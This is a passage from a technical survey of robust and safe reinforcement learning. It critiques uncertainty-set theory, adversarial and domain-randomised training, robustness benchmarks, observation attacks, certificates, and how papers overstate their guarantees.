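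The data also come from the nominal model, while the worst-case model may visit different states. If a robot slips 10% of the time in the nominal model and 19.5% of the time in the worst case, a run of five slips is 28 times as likely in the worst case but appears only about once per 100,000 attempts in the data. A total variation set can even move probability to states that never follow a given action in the data. Theoretical results for these sets therefore often rely on a known failure state with no reward and no way out, which makes $V_{\min}$ zero. A $\chi^2$ or KL set avoids this problem because it can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already allows.

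Deep methods must also learn the minimisation. Each state-action pair has its own best cap $\eta$, so they train a second network to predict it. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends earlier results that justify this approach. If the class of cap functions is rich enough, maximising the average of the dual expression over the data gives the same average as solving every pair separately. If the class is too small, the values are too pessimistic on average, by an unknown amount.

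In a continuous state space, even writing down a rectangular uncertainty set is difficult, because it needs a set of distributions for each of uncountably many states, and the worst case at one state need not resemble the worst case at a nearby one. A formula such as "all distributions within this radius of the nominal one" is easy to state, but an algorithm still can't update every state.

### A limit on how far the worst case can go

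One solution is to keep the worst-case model close enough to the nominal model that the nominal weights still work. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) combined the robust operator with a projection onto a smaller class of functions, and proved that the method succeeds under certain technical conditions. According to Li and colleagues, this approach requires that no model in the set give any transition $1/\gamma$ or more times its nominal probability.

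To see where the condition comes from, let $c$ be the largest ratio and fix a policy. After one robust update, the gap between two value estimates at a state is at most $\gamma c$ times their average gap at the next state under the nominal model. If states are weighted by their long-run frequencies in that model, averaging over next states can't increase the root-mean-square gap, because these frequencies stay the same from one step to the next. The update therefore multiplies the root-mean-square gap by at most $\gamma c$, and a least-squares fit with the same weights can't enlarge it.

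At $\gamma=0.99$, the ratio must stay below 1.0101, so a 10% chance of failure can rise only to 10.1%. In the bridge example, the worst case triples the chance of getting stuck, which would require a discount factor below 1/3. *Deep SPI* has the same threshold for its importance ratios, but an algorithm designer can meet it by taking smaller policy steps, whereas here the ratio describes the uncertainty the guarantee is supposed to cover.

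Standard divergence sets can violate the condition at any useful discount factor, because they let rare events become many times more likely. With a $\chi^2$ radius of 0.1, an outcome with a nominal probability of 0.0001 can become about 33 times as likely. A 2023 method by Zhou and others uses differently shaped sets, but Mandal and colleagues report that its sufficient condition for contraction limits the radius in proportion to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* concedes that its version of the assumption "might appear artificially restrictive", but says its contraction proof needs it.

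### Fitting the worst case from data

Robust fitted Q-iteration, introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) by Panaganti and others, relies on the function class instead of a small set. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration repeatedly trains a function to predict $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $V$ comes from the previous round. The robust version, for a total variation set with a failure state, first trains the cap function $\eta(s,a)$ on the dual expression. It then uses the target

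$$r+\gamma\big[\min(V(s'),\eta(s,a))-\rho\,\eta(s,a)\big].$$

If the class satisfies Bellman completeness for the robust operator, fitting adds no approximation error even with a large uncertainty set, and the ratio condition is unnecessary. As in ordinary offline learning, the data must also cover what the policies would visit, and here the cap class must be rich enough too. Ghosh and colleagues describe the coverage requirement as global. Data can't confirm completeness or this kind of coverage, so good benchmark scores for a neural version wouldn't show that the theorem applies to it.

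Mandal and colleagues prove a bound for $\chi^2$ sets, linear features and a single continuing trajectory. The square root in the $\chi^2$ dual causes a difficulty that the total variation dual doesn't have. Suppose the quantity under the root is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The root of its average is 1.41, but the average of the roots is 1, so taking the root of each sample gives the wrong answer. They avoid this with the identity

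$$\sqrt z=\min_{u>0}\Big(\frac{z}{2u}+\frac u2\Big).$$

For a fixed $u$, the right-hand side is linear in $z$, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm learns $u$ and $\eta$ as functions of the state and action.

It freezes the current values for a block of data, learns the worst case for those values, and then fits the updated values. The proof relies only on the exact robust operator being a contraction, which is true for every $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\mathcal E_Q$ be the largest error, at any state-action pair, in fitting a robust update of a function in the class. This error adds up to $\mathcal E_Q/(1-\gamma)$ to the final bound, regardless of the amount of data. In the two-state example, with both states weighted equally, $\gamma=0.9$ and values clipped to $[-10, 10]$, $\mathcal E_Q$ is 3.6, so this term is 36, which is larger than the greatest possible error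 of 20.

The theorem also requires a finite MDP, fixed features and a data-collecting policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. Halving the error takes about 64 times as much data, and the constants are enormous. For a problem with only two state-action pairs, both visited equally often, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a radius of 0.25, the formula requires more than $10^{29}$ transitions to choose a policy within 1 of the best robust return, on a scale from −10 to 10. In practice, though, the algorithm's values approached the exact robust solution within six million transitions on a small gridworld with a cliff.

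Mandal and colleagues also tested neural versions on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. During training, the motor reversed 10% of nonzero commands, and the uncertainty set allowed any reversal probability from 0 to 25%. When tested at 25%, the two robust versions scored 129 and 125 points more than the ordinary one, with 95% intervals of 95 to 164 and 86 to 165 over ten training runs. They say their theory doesn't cover these networks, which learn their own features. The test also didn't measure the worst case, because a rectangular set allows a reversal probability of 25% in states where reversals hurt and zero where they help, which could lower the return more than a constant 25%.

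### Learning while acting

Ghosh and colleagues study an agent that starts without data and learns by acting in the nominal environment. They measure its regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over all episodes. Their algorithm keeps every value function with a small robust Bellman error on the data so far and follows the most optimistic one. The regret bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. This is roughly how many policies the agent could try in turn, with each one revealing a Bellman error that earlier experience missed. With linear features, under further assumptions about the transitions, the dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

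The paper presents the bound as needing no coverage assumption, but the proof has a gap at this point. It first expresses the overestimate of a policy's return as a sum of Bellman errors along worst-case trajectories, then replaces those trajectories with nominal ones without justification.

A small example shows why this fails. A risky action leads to state A, worth 10, with probability 0.99 and otherwise to state B, worth 0. The worst case raises the probability of B to 0.21, so the action's robust value is 7.9. A safe alternative is worth 8. Suppose the agent overestimates B by 1 and makes no other Bellman error. It then values the risky action at 8.11, takes it, and loses 0.1 in worst-case return. The average error along nominal trajectories is only 0.01, but if the lemma held, it would be at least as large as the loss. Repairing the bound would require a coverage condition, which limits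 how much more often a state is visited in the worst case than under the nominal model. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) extends the method to two-player games and does use coverage conditions to connect the two kinds of trajectory.

Another problem with the result for KL sets is that its data requirement is proportional to the square of the set's radius, so the requirement falls to zero as the set shrinks to an ordinary MDP. But ordinary MDPs also take data to learn, and Ghosh and colleagues list a tabular lower bound that grows as the radius shrinks.

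The experiments on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, used random exploration and two kinds of network in place of the optimistic search. The robust agent did better than three non-robust ones when the pole's length was changed, the motor was weakened or random actions were added. With poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, it scored near 500, while the best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. These results come from three training runs per setting.

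The robust update in the published pseudocode is not the one in the theory. With $g$ as the cap network, the code computes

$$D=(g-V)_+-(1-\rho)\,g.$$

The theory requires choosing $g$ to minimise the average of $D$ and then using $-D$ as the worst-case value. The code instead trains $g$ to bring $D$ close to zero and uses $V+D$. In the bridge example, the worst case is 11, but the code's formula would give an average of $15-11=4$ with the correct cap of 20. A cap of zero would minimise the code's training loss but give 15, the ordinary non-robust value.

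A correct robust update would also be a strange choice for this task at the radius of 0.6 used against random actions. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, so if the state space includes a failure state, the worst case topples the pole with probability 0.6 at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the robust problem is then equivalent to an ordinary one with a discount factor of 0.396, and the highest return it can guarantee is about 1.7. The experiments show that the modified agent copes better with these changes, but they don't test the robust theory.

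### Sampling from the worst case

The remaining option is to collect data from the worst-case model itself. Li and colleagues do this for continuous states by building the uncertainty set from a finite number of simulators. For a drone, each simulator could have different wind conditions. The set contains every mixture of the simulators, and the mixing weights can differ from state to state.

Finding the worst case is then a game against an imaginary opponent who picks a simulator at each step. For a fixed policy and a fixed opponent, the algorithm runs the chosen simulators and estimates values from the resulting trajectories. The data come from the model under evaluation, so the projected update contracts as it does in an ordinary MDP. The opponent then puts more weight on simulators with low estimated values, and the process repeats. The algorithm computes these weights only when it reaches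 a state, so it never stores them for the whole state space.

This works for every discount factor and any size of set. The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target error $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. But the designer needs a working simulator for every scenario, and fixed linear features have to represent the values of every policy against every opponent. For evaluating a single policy, the theorem's error bound is never below $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the systematic error in the estimated values. At $\gamma=0.9$, a systematic error of 0.1 means the bound is at least 4, on a scale from 0 to 10.

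| Work | Uncertainty set | Data access | Function class | Guarantee | Neural test under the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | Rectangular, transition ratios below $1/\gamma$ | Sampled transitions | Linear | Convergence of projected iteration | No, the test was a simulated option-pricing problem |
| *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* | Total variation | Fixed dataset with global coverage | General, complete | Near-optimal robust policy | Data can't confirm the assumptions |
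| Mandal and colleagues | $\chi^2$ | One continuing trajectory | Fixed linear features | Bound on the error in robust values | No, the pendulum networks fall outside the theory |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Total variation, $\chi^2$, KL | Online interaction | General, complete | Regret bound, with a gap in the proof | No, the CartPole agent uses a different update |
| Li and colleagues | Mixtures of simulators | Samples from every simulator | Fixed linear features | High-probability error bound | No neural test in the main text |

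### When the true environment lies outside the set

The worst-case return of 12.9 in the first section's robot problem was calculated on the assumption that crossings succeed at least 20% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the robot still crosses and earns less than it would by staying at the depot.

For a rectangular set, the row-error bound from the tabular proofs limits how far the return can fall below the robust value. If every true row is within an $\ell_1$ distance $e$ of some row in the set, the shortfall is at most $\gamma eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $V_{\max}=20$, this bound is 1.8 for $e=0.01$ and 18 for $e=0.1$.

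Small physical changes can put the environment far outside the uncertainty set. CartPole is deterministic, so a longer pole leads to a different next state with certainty, and the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Every total variation set in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments excludes that change. A KL or $\chi^2$ set would exclude it at any radius, because such a set contains only the original transition when that transition is deterministic.

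More data can justify a smaller radius only if the environment stays the same. Li and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the number of recorded transitions how far conditions may shift after deployment. Expert knowledge is also hard to convert into a radius. Suppose a shop's daily orders follow a Poisson distribution and the average rises by one order per day. The KL divergence between the new and old distributions is 0.005 if the old average was 100, but 3.7 if it was 0.01.

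Mixtures of simulators are easier to interpret, but they can leave out intermediate conditions. For example, if two simulators draw Poisson demand with averages of 10 and 20, no mixture of them reproduces Poisson demand with an average of 15. An equal mixture has the right average, but its variance is 40 instead of 15. A designer who wants a guarantee for that case has to add another simulator or prove that the existing mixtures include a demand distribution at least as bad.

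## Adversarial and simulator-based training as a stand-in for the worst case

Most deep robust learning searches for bad environments by experiment instead of computing a minimum with the robust Bellman operator. Some methods train a second network to disturb the agent, and others run several simulators with different physical settings. Suppose such a search ends with a policy $\hat\pi$ and the worst environment it could find, $\hat P$. If $\hat P$ lies in the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, then

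$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\hat\pi,P)\ \le\ J(\hat\pi,\hat P).$$

A guarantee concerns a policy's true worst-case performance, but an experiment measures its performance under the worst conditions the search found. A better search can only lower the measured value, so apart from sampling error, a robustness score is an upper bound on worst-case performance. A fragile policy gets a high score if the adversary is weak enough.

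### An adversary that applies forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains two networks together. One controls a simulated robot, and the other pushes on parts of it, such as its feet, and earns the negative of the robot's reward. The idea is that many modelling errors act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion.

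The theoretical objective is $\max_\mu\min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)$, where $\mu$ is the robot's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's, and each candidate $\mu$ is evaluated against its own worst adversary. The RARL algorithm instead alternates between two easier problems. It improves $\mu$ against the current $\nu$ for a few rounds of TRPO, then improves $\nu$ against the current $\mu$.

Adversarial training can cycle instead of converging. Suppose the delivery robot can cross by a north or a south bridge, and the adversary can obstruct one of them. Crossing has a return of 18 on the clear bridge and 6 on the obstructed one. Choosing by a coin toss guarantees an average of 12, which is better than the 10 from staying at the depot. If the two sides take turns choosing their best response, the robot switches to the clear bridge, the adversary obstructs it, and the robot switches back. If training stops just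 after the robot's turn, the measured return is 18 but the worst case is 6. If both sides instead take small gradient steps on their probabilities of choosing each bridge, the probabilities cycle around one half without converging to it.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) add in *RRLS* that gradient methods can stop at points that don't solve the max-min problem. Some later methods therefore train against a population of adversaries. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes finding the true solution with deep networks as potentially prohibitive.

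The adversary's strength is also hard to set. In simulated driving tests, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that variants of RARL did poorly on safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent and destabilise training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some attacks make the task unsolvable for any policy. Weakening the adversary until training succeeds shrinks the uncertainty set the policy is trained for. Pinto and colleagues argue that a stronger adversary makes RARL optimise for a lower percentile of returns, but they give no formula for converting a force into a percentile.

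Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) used a stricter test than many later papers. It trained 50 policies per task, froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies held up better than those of plain TRPO and coped better with changes in mass and friction. However, the new adversaries applied the same kinds of force as the ones in training. The abstract says that RARL outperforms the baseline even when tested without an adversary. This is true of the average over 50 policies on the four tasks plotted. When only the best policy from each method is compared, RARL won on two of five tasks, tied on one and was slightly behind on two.

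### An adversary that alters actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the other, the environment receives the weighted average $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$.

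The replacement version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. For finitely many states, Tessler and colleagues prove that its values converge to the max-min solution, with the largest error shrinking by a factor of $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$ per round, where $\eta$ is the size of the adversary's update. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, halving the error takes about 700 rounds. Each round requires the exactly optimal policy against the current adversary. The deep version, which they call a heuristic, instead takes ten gradient steps for the agent, then one for the adversary. In the blended version, the best policy may need to be random, but their networks are deterministic.

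In theory, the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference in the replacement version. In practice, performance fell when the adversary received more updates than the agent. The researchers suggest that the agent may have had too few updates, or that training may have settled on a poor solution sooner. They chose $\alpha$ and the update ratio by testing on a hopping robot with masses not used in training and no adversary. This test can favour settings with a weak adversary because it doesn't measure resistance to a strong one.

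In further tests, they changed the robots' masses and replaced some actions with random ones. Both versions beat the ordinary algorithm in most domains, although the replacement version did worse than it on an inverted pendulum. Random actions are milder than a worst case. If one of five available actions is harmful and 10% of actions are replaced, random replacement picks the harmful action in 2% of steps, while an adversary could pick it in 10%.

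Even an exact solution covers only failures that the agent's own actions can reproduce. With $\alpha=0.1$, the delivery robot's policy of crossing and then serving has a worst-case return of about 16.1. The adversary can sometimes make the robot stay at the depot or idle, but it can't damage the bridge. If crossings succeed only 10% of the time, the same policy's return is about 9.5.

### The worst of three simulators

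Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, put the minimum directly into the training target. They choose three versions of the simulator, for example with three pole lengths. The agent acts in the normal version, and at each update the three others supply alternative next states $s'_1,s'_2,s'_3$. The value network then trains towards

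$$r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}Q(s'_i,a'_i),$$

where $a'_i$ is the policy's action in $s'_i$. With exact values and no randomness, this is the robust Bellman update for the current policy over a set of three models. With a network, the fitting problems from the previous section return.

Taking the minimum of single samples causes another error if outcomes are random. Suppose that in all three simulators, crossing leads to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. The worst-case average is 10. But the lowest of three samples is 20 only if all three crossings reach the state worth 20, which happens one time in eight, so the update uses 2.5 on average. This makes the agent too cautious. Physics simulators that are largely deterministic mostly avoid the problem.

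Mankowitz and colleagues tested on three unseen, hand-picked settings in each of nine domains, with five repetitions. They report that the robust agent outperformed the ordinary one, even when the ordinary agent had more samples and more varied ones, and that it also outperformed an agent trained with random variation of the simulator. But a softer version, which averages over the three simulators instead of taking the minimum, also outperformed the ordinary agent, so taking the minimum can't be the only source of the gains.

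### Random variation of the simulator

Domain randomisation draws new physical settings for each training episode, such as masses and friction. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{P\sim w}\big[J(\pi,P)\big],$$

where $w$ is the distribution over simulators. This is much easier to optimise than a max-min problem, because every episode gives an unbiased sample of the objective. There is no adversary to train and nothing to go round in circles.

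But it is an average. Suppose the bridge collapses in 5% of the simulators, where crossing returns 0. Crossing then averages $0.95\times18=17.1$ across all the simulators, so training favours it over staying, which always returns 10.

A high average does limit how bad the worst case can be when there are few simulators. If the return is at most 18 in each of two equally likely simulators and the average is 17, the return in the worse one is at least 16. With a thousand simulators and an average of 17.9, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −82, which is vacuous because no return here is negative.

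### How the benchmarks search

Zouitine and colleagues compared these approaches on five simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. They varied three physical parameters together, such as friction and the masses of two body parts, and tested each policy on a uniform grid of settings. The table shows scores averaged over the robots. They are scaled so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm, scores 0 and M2TD3, which trains an adversary to choose the physical parameters, scores 1.

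| Method | Worst-case score | Robots where it beat TD3 | Average-case score | Robots where it beat TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 5 of 5 | 1.68 | 5 of 5 |
| RARL | 0.33 | 5 of 5 | −0.30 | 2 of 5 |
| Blended actions | −0.58 | 0 of 5 | −0.58 | 1 of 5 |

In the worst case, the four methods beat TD3 in 15 of 20 comparisons, though some leads were tiny compared with the variation between runs. Domain randomisation had the best average, as its objective would suggest. M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on the same parameters that the test varied, whereas the adversary in the blended-action method never changes a mass, which may explain much of that method's poor result.

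A grid does search for the minimum, but it doesn't scale. Ten values for each of three parameters give 1,000 environments, while ten parameters would give 10 billion. The grid can miss bad settings between its points, and it holds the parameters fixed throughout an episode, whereas a rectangular set lets them change at every step. Both limitations can make the estimated minimum too high, while noise tends to make it too low. If all 1,000 environments were equally hard, the lowest measured average would be about 3.2 standard errors too low.

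*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and physics. Most of its experiments use Gaussian noise or preset changes instead of searching for harmful disturbances. The experiments ran standard and robust algorithms on different tasks, so the results can't show how often one kind beats the other. One experiment does show the value of a better search. A PPO agent's score fell more when a language model that saw the state and reward chose the observation noise than when the noise was drawn uniformly, with values between 0.2 and 0.8 in both cases. An attacker trained for the purpose might lower the score further.

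Papers that introduce a single method often test a few preset changes to the environment. *DR-SAC* (2025), which adds a distributionally robust objective to the standard algorithm SAC, reports a 35% higher score than SAC when a pendulum's length changes by 20%. This result is an average over 50 episodes at one chosen length.

The broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 robust and six ordinary algorithms, each with five training runs, on tasks from walking to driving. Of the 220 test settings, 212 change a single physical factor, such as gravity or wind, to a preset value. The other eight apply fixed rules that oppose or rotate the agent's actions. On a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. These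 scores are averages over settings, so they don't measure the worst case even among the settings tested.

The robust methods' lead over the ordinary group also depends on their base algorithms, so Chen and colleagues compared each method with its own base algorithm where possible.

| Kind of robust method | Methods compared | Gain over base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 3 | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
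| Online, changes the training environment | 2 | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 1 | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, changes the data | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generates imagined futures | 3 | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

The gain is clearly positive for three of the five kinds. Even for those three, some comparisons give the robust method an advantage in training. Two of the online methods trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO. On the walking robots, the domain-randomised version of SAC trained with gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, and the mildest gravity tests use the two ends of that range.

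Changing one factor at a time also misses harmful combinations. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues applied several changes at once to a hopping robot and a robot arm. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single change did.

A policy can also become unsafe while its score holds steady. On a drawer-opening task with physical settings outside the training range, domain-randomised PPO matched the 99.6% success rate of a method designed to respect safety limits. But none of the PPO policy's episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84% for the other method.

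### False sensor readings

An attack on observations leaves the physics unchanged. In each state $s$, the adversary shows the agent a false reading $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$ of nearby readings, and the agent acts on it. Zhang and others formalised this in 2020 as the state-adversarial MDP, with the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in B(s)} J(\pi\circ\nu),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the behaviour that results when policy $\pi$ acts on the false readings.

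Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which the attacker's actions are the false readings and its reward is the negative of the agent's. In the tabular case, dynamic programming solves this exactly. Choosing a policy to withstand such attacks is harder. If a false reading can make the depot look like the far district, the robot can't choose its actions in those two states separately, which rules out the state-by-state maximisation used in many tabular proofs.

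With large or continuous state spaces, even the attack on a fixed policy has to be approximate. One attack that needs little computation picks the false reading that changes the current action most. Suppose the robot normally crosses and serves for a return of 18. At the depot, one false reading makes it stay every time. Another makes it drive into the river with probability 0.6, ending all reward, and otherwise cross. The first reading changes the action more, so this attack uses it, and the measured return is 10. The second would lower the return further, to $0.4\times18=7.2$.

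Learned attacks account for longer-term effects because the attacker is trained on whole episodes. In 2021 Zhang and others trained such attackers with reinforcement learning and lowered the scores of agents protected by the earlier defence. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) describes a 2024 attack that linked perturbations over time and degraded robust agents further. *RoAd-RL* (2026) concludes that no defence works everywhere and warns that adversarial training may not generalise to unseen attacks.

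Measured robustness therefore depends as much on the attack used in the test as on the defence. Chen and colleagues attack observations with a gradient method that they say needs a policy network without memory. The defence that performed best in their observation tests uses memory, so part of its lead may come from facing a weaker attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It trains three kinds of attacker separately for each agent and reports the lowest of the three returns. However, it also selects which agent to report by performance under attack, which favours agents whose attackers happened to train badly. Training new attackers against the selected agent would correct for this.

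*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) estimates the worst case from ordinary training trajectories, without a separate attacker, and reports the highest worst-case returns in its benchmarks. Like the importance-sampling tests above, this estimate would probably be unreliable if an attack leads to behaviour that is rare in those trajectories.

### What a certificate covers

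A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof covering every attack up to a given size. One kind relaxes the network by computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer, over the whole range of readings allowed for a given state. If these bounds show that the chosen action's score stays above all the others, no allowed reading can change the action.

The limits are valid but can be loose, because the simplest version treats units as independent. Suppose two units both equal the same reading, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference is always 0, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness can accumulate over layers. Tighter relaxations track some of the dependencies between units but require more computation.

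If the action is certified in every state the policy can reach, attacks can't change the policy's behaviour. But a single uncertified state may let an attacker steer the agent into states nobody has checked, so a certificate for one state doesn't guarantee the return. For stochastic policies, the performance difference identity gives a weaker result. If false readings can shift at most a share $\alpha$ of the action probability in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, the loss in return is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 20.

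Randomised smoothing certifies whole episodes without examining the network. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that its return reaches a chosen threshold without an attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in 2021 that if the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$, the return still reaches the threshold with probability at least

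$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far.

Suppose all 600 test episodes without an attack reach the threshold. As in the earlier test of a finished policy, $p$ is then at least 99.5% at 95% confidence. The certified probability is 94% for attacks of total length $\sigma$, 72% for $2\sigma$, and 8% for $4\sigma$.

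A long horizon makes this demanding. When Chen and colleagues train the hopping robot against false readings, the adversary can change each of 11 normalised readings by 0.075 at each of up to 1,000 steps. The combined Euclidean length of these changes can reach $0.075\times\sqrt{11{,}000}\approx7.9$. To certify 94% against this attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9, about eight times the normal spread of the readings, and the robot probably could not walk.

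The certificate applies only to the policy with added noise, in the environment and over the episode length used to measure $p$. It doesn't cover a heavier robot or a weaker motor. It also doesn't limit how far the return may fall in episodes that miss the threshold, or how much return an attack may remove in episodes that meet it. If the delivery robot's return is normally 18 and the threshold is 5, an attack may lower the return to 5 in every episode without violating the certificate.

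The size of a perturbation may also be a poor guide to its harm. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the strongest blur did but barely affected performance, whereas that blur cut performance to a third of normal.

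## How deep results are described as if they were certified

A certificate holds only under the assumptions of its proof. Many people read only a paper's abstract and conclusion, so they rely on the wording there to know which results a theorem covers.

In their conclusion, Laroche and colleagues call SPIBB-DQN "the first deep batch algorithm allowing policy improvement in a safe manner". Their safety theorem assumes a finite MDP and real visit counts, and the neural version has neither. Only the helicopter experiment supports the claim. A few lines earlier, they call the tabular algorithm "provably safe", so a reader could easily take both phrases to mean the same thing. They repeatedly warn that the looser tabular variant has no safety guarantee, but the main text includes no such warning about SPIBB-DQN.

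The abstract of *Deep SPI* presents its algorithm as performing well on Atari "while retaining theoretical guarantees". In the body of the paper, Delgrange and colleagues write more accurately that the theorems "inspire" a practical algorithm. They also concede that strictly limiting the importance ratio is much harder in practice, which is why they use PPO's clipped objective. Yet they hold a competing method, DeepMDP, to a stricter standard, writing that "none of the SPI guarantees presented in this paper apply" to it. Their reason is that DeepMDP's extra losses can push the policy outside the permitted range, but clipping doesn't keep DeepSPI's policy inside that range either.

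### When a statistical test becomes a guarantee

Other papers apply the word "guarantee" to approximate statistical tests. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, test each new policy on recorded trajectories before deploying it. They weight the recorded costs by importance ratios and use a t-test to compute what they call a "guaranteed upper bound" on the new policy's cost. They describe the whole procedure as "correct-by-construction". They acknowledge that the t-test assumes a normally distributed average, which they call reasonable for large samples.

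The assumption is riskier here than in the tests of Thomas and colleagues, where missing the long upper tail only made the lower bound more conservative. Checking a cost limit requires an upper bound, so missing the tail makes a dangerous policy look safe.

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy takes an icy shortcut in one trip out of 1,000, and the shortcut always ends in the river at a cost of 1. A new policy would take it in one trip out of 10, and the limit on average cost is 0.01. With 100 recorded trips, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the shortcut. Every weighted cost is then zero, and so is the t-test's upper bound, so the new policy passes although its true cost is ten times the limit. The test is supposed to make this mistake at most 5% of the time, but getting the error rate that low would take about 3,000 recorded trips. With Hoeffding's inequality and weighted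 costs of up to 100, the margin added to the 100-trip estimate would be about 12, and the policy would fail.

Berducci and Grosu's algorithm can also test one candidate policy after another on the same data and return the first that passes. Their proof treats the returned policy as if it were the only one tested.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, make a stronger claim about a similar method for self-driving cars, writing that each new policy's performance "always surpasses that of previous policies". Their only support for "always" is a bootstrap test with a default confidence level of 90%. The paper's Theorem 1 proves that importance-weighted returns are unbiased estimates, which doesn't imply that any update improves the policy. Even their formula for the confidence level concerns the sample mean, not the policy's true return.

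When a candidate fails, the algorithm keeps the test data, adds new trajectories and tests the next candidate on the enlarged set. If ten successive candidates were all worse than the current policy and each had a 10% chance of passing, independent tests would pass at least one of them 65% of the time. These tests share data and so are dependent, which means the actual figure could be higher or lower.

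Theocharous and colleagues, like Thomas and colleagues, call the same bootstrap only "semi-safe". But even they end the discussion by describing all three of their methods, including the t-test, as ways to get "performance guarantees".

### Recent claims beside their theorems

Some recent papers use wording that is not wrong but invites a broader reading than their theorems support. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies agents with a filter that overrides unsafe actions. Its theory concerns asymptotic performance, meaning performance as training continues indefinitely. The paper says its benchmark evaluation "directly validates" the theorem, but results from a finite training run can't confirm a prediction about the limit, even when they are consistent with it.

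Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, modify PPO with a penalty that grows as the agent approaches a cost limit. In the abstract they promise "theoretical guarantees", and the bound they describe there limits how far the result may fall short of the optimum. Given the title, a reader might instead expect a bound on how often the agent exceeds the cost limit.

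*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines safe policy improvement (SPI) with a shield built from a dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states. The abstract describes the method as "guaranteeing, with high probability, a safe policy" and reports that shielding helps most when data are scarce. That is also when an SPI guarantee is weakest, so the experiments with little data support the method but do not show that its performance guarantee is useful there.

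The language-model paper by Chittepu and colleagues has "High-Confidence Safety Constraints" in its title, and its theorem does cover the final neural network, under the assumptions discussed earlier.

| Work and wording | Setting of the theorem | Setting of the experiment | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues: "in a safe manner" | Finite MDP, real visit counts | Simulated helicopter, neural network, pseudo-counts | Mean and 10%-CVaR over 300 runs |
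| Delgrange and colleagues: "while retaining theoretical guarantees" | Exact updates in a finite MDP, or ratios below $1/\gamma$ with a fixed encoder | Atari, clipped objective, changing encoder | Game scores and model losses |
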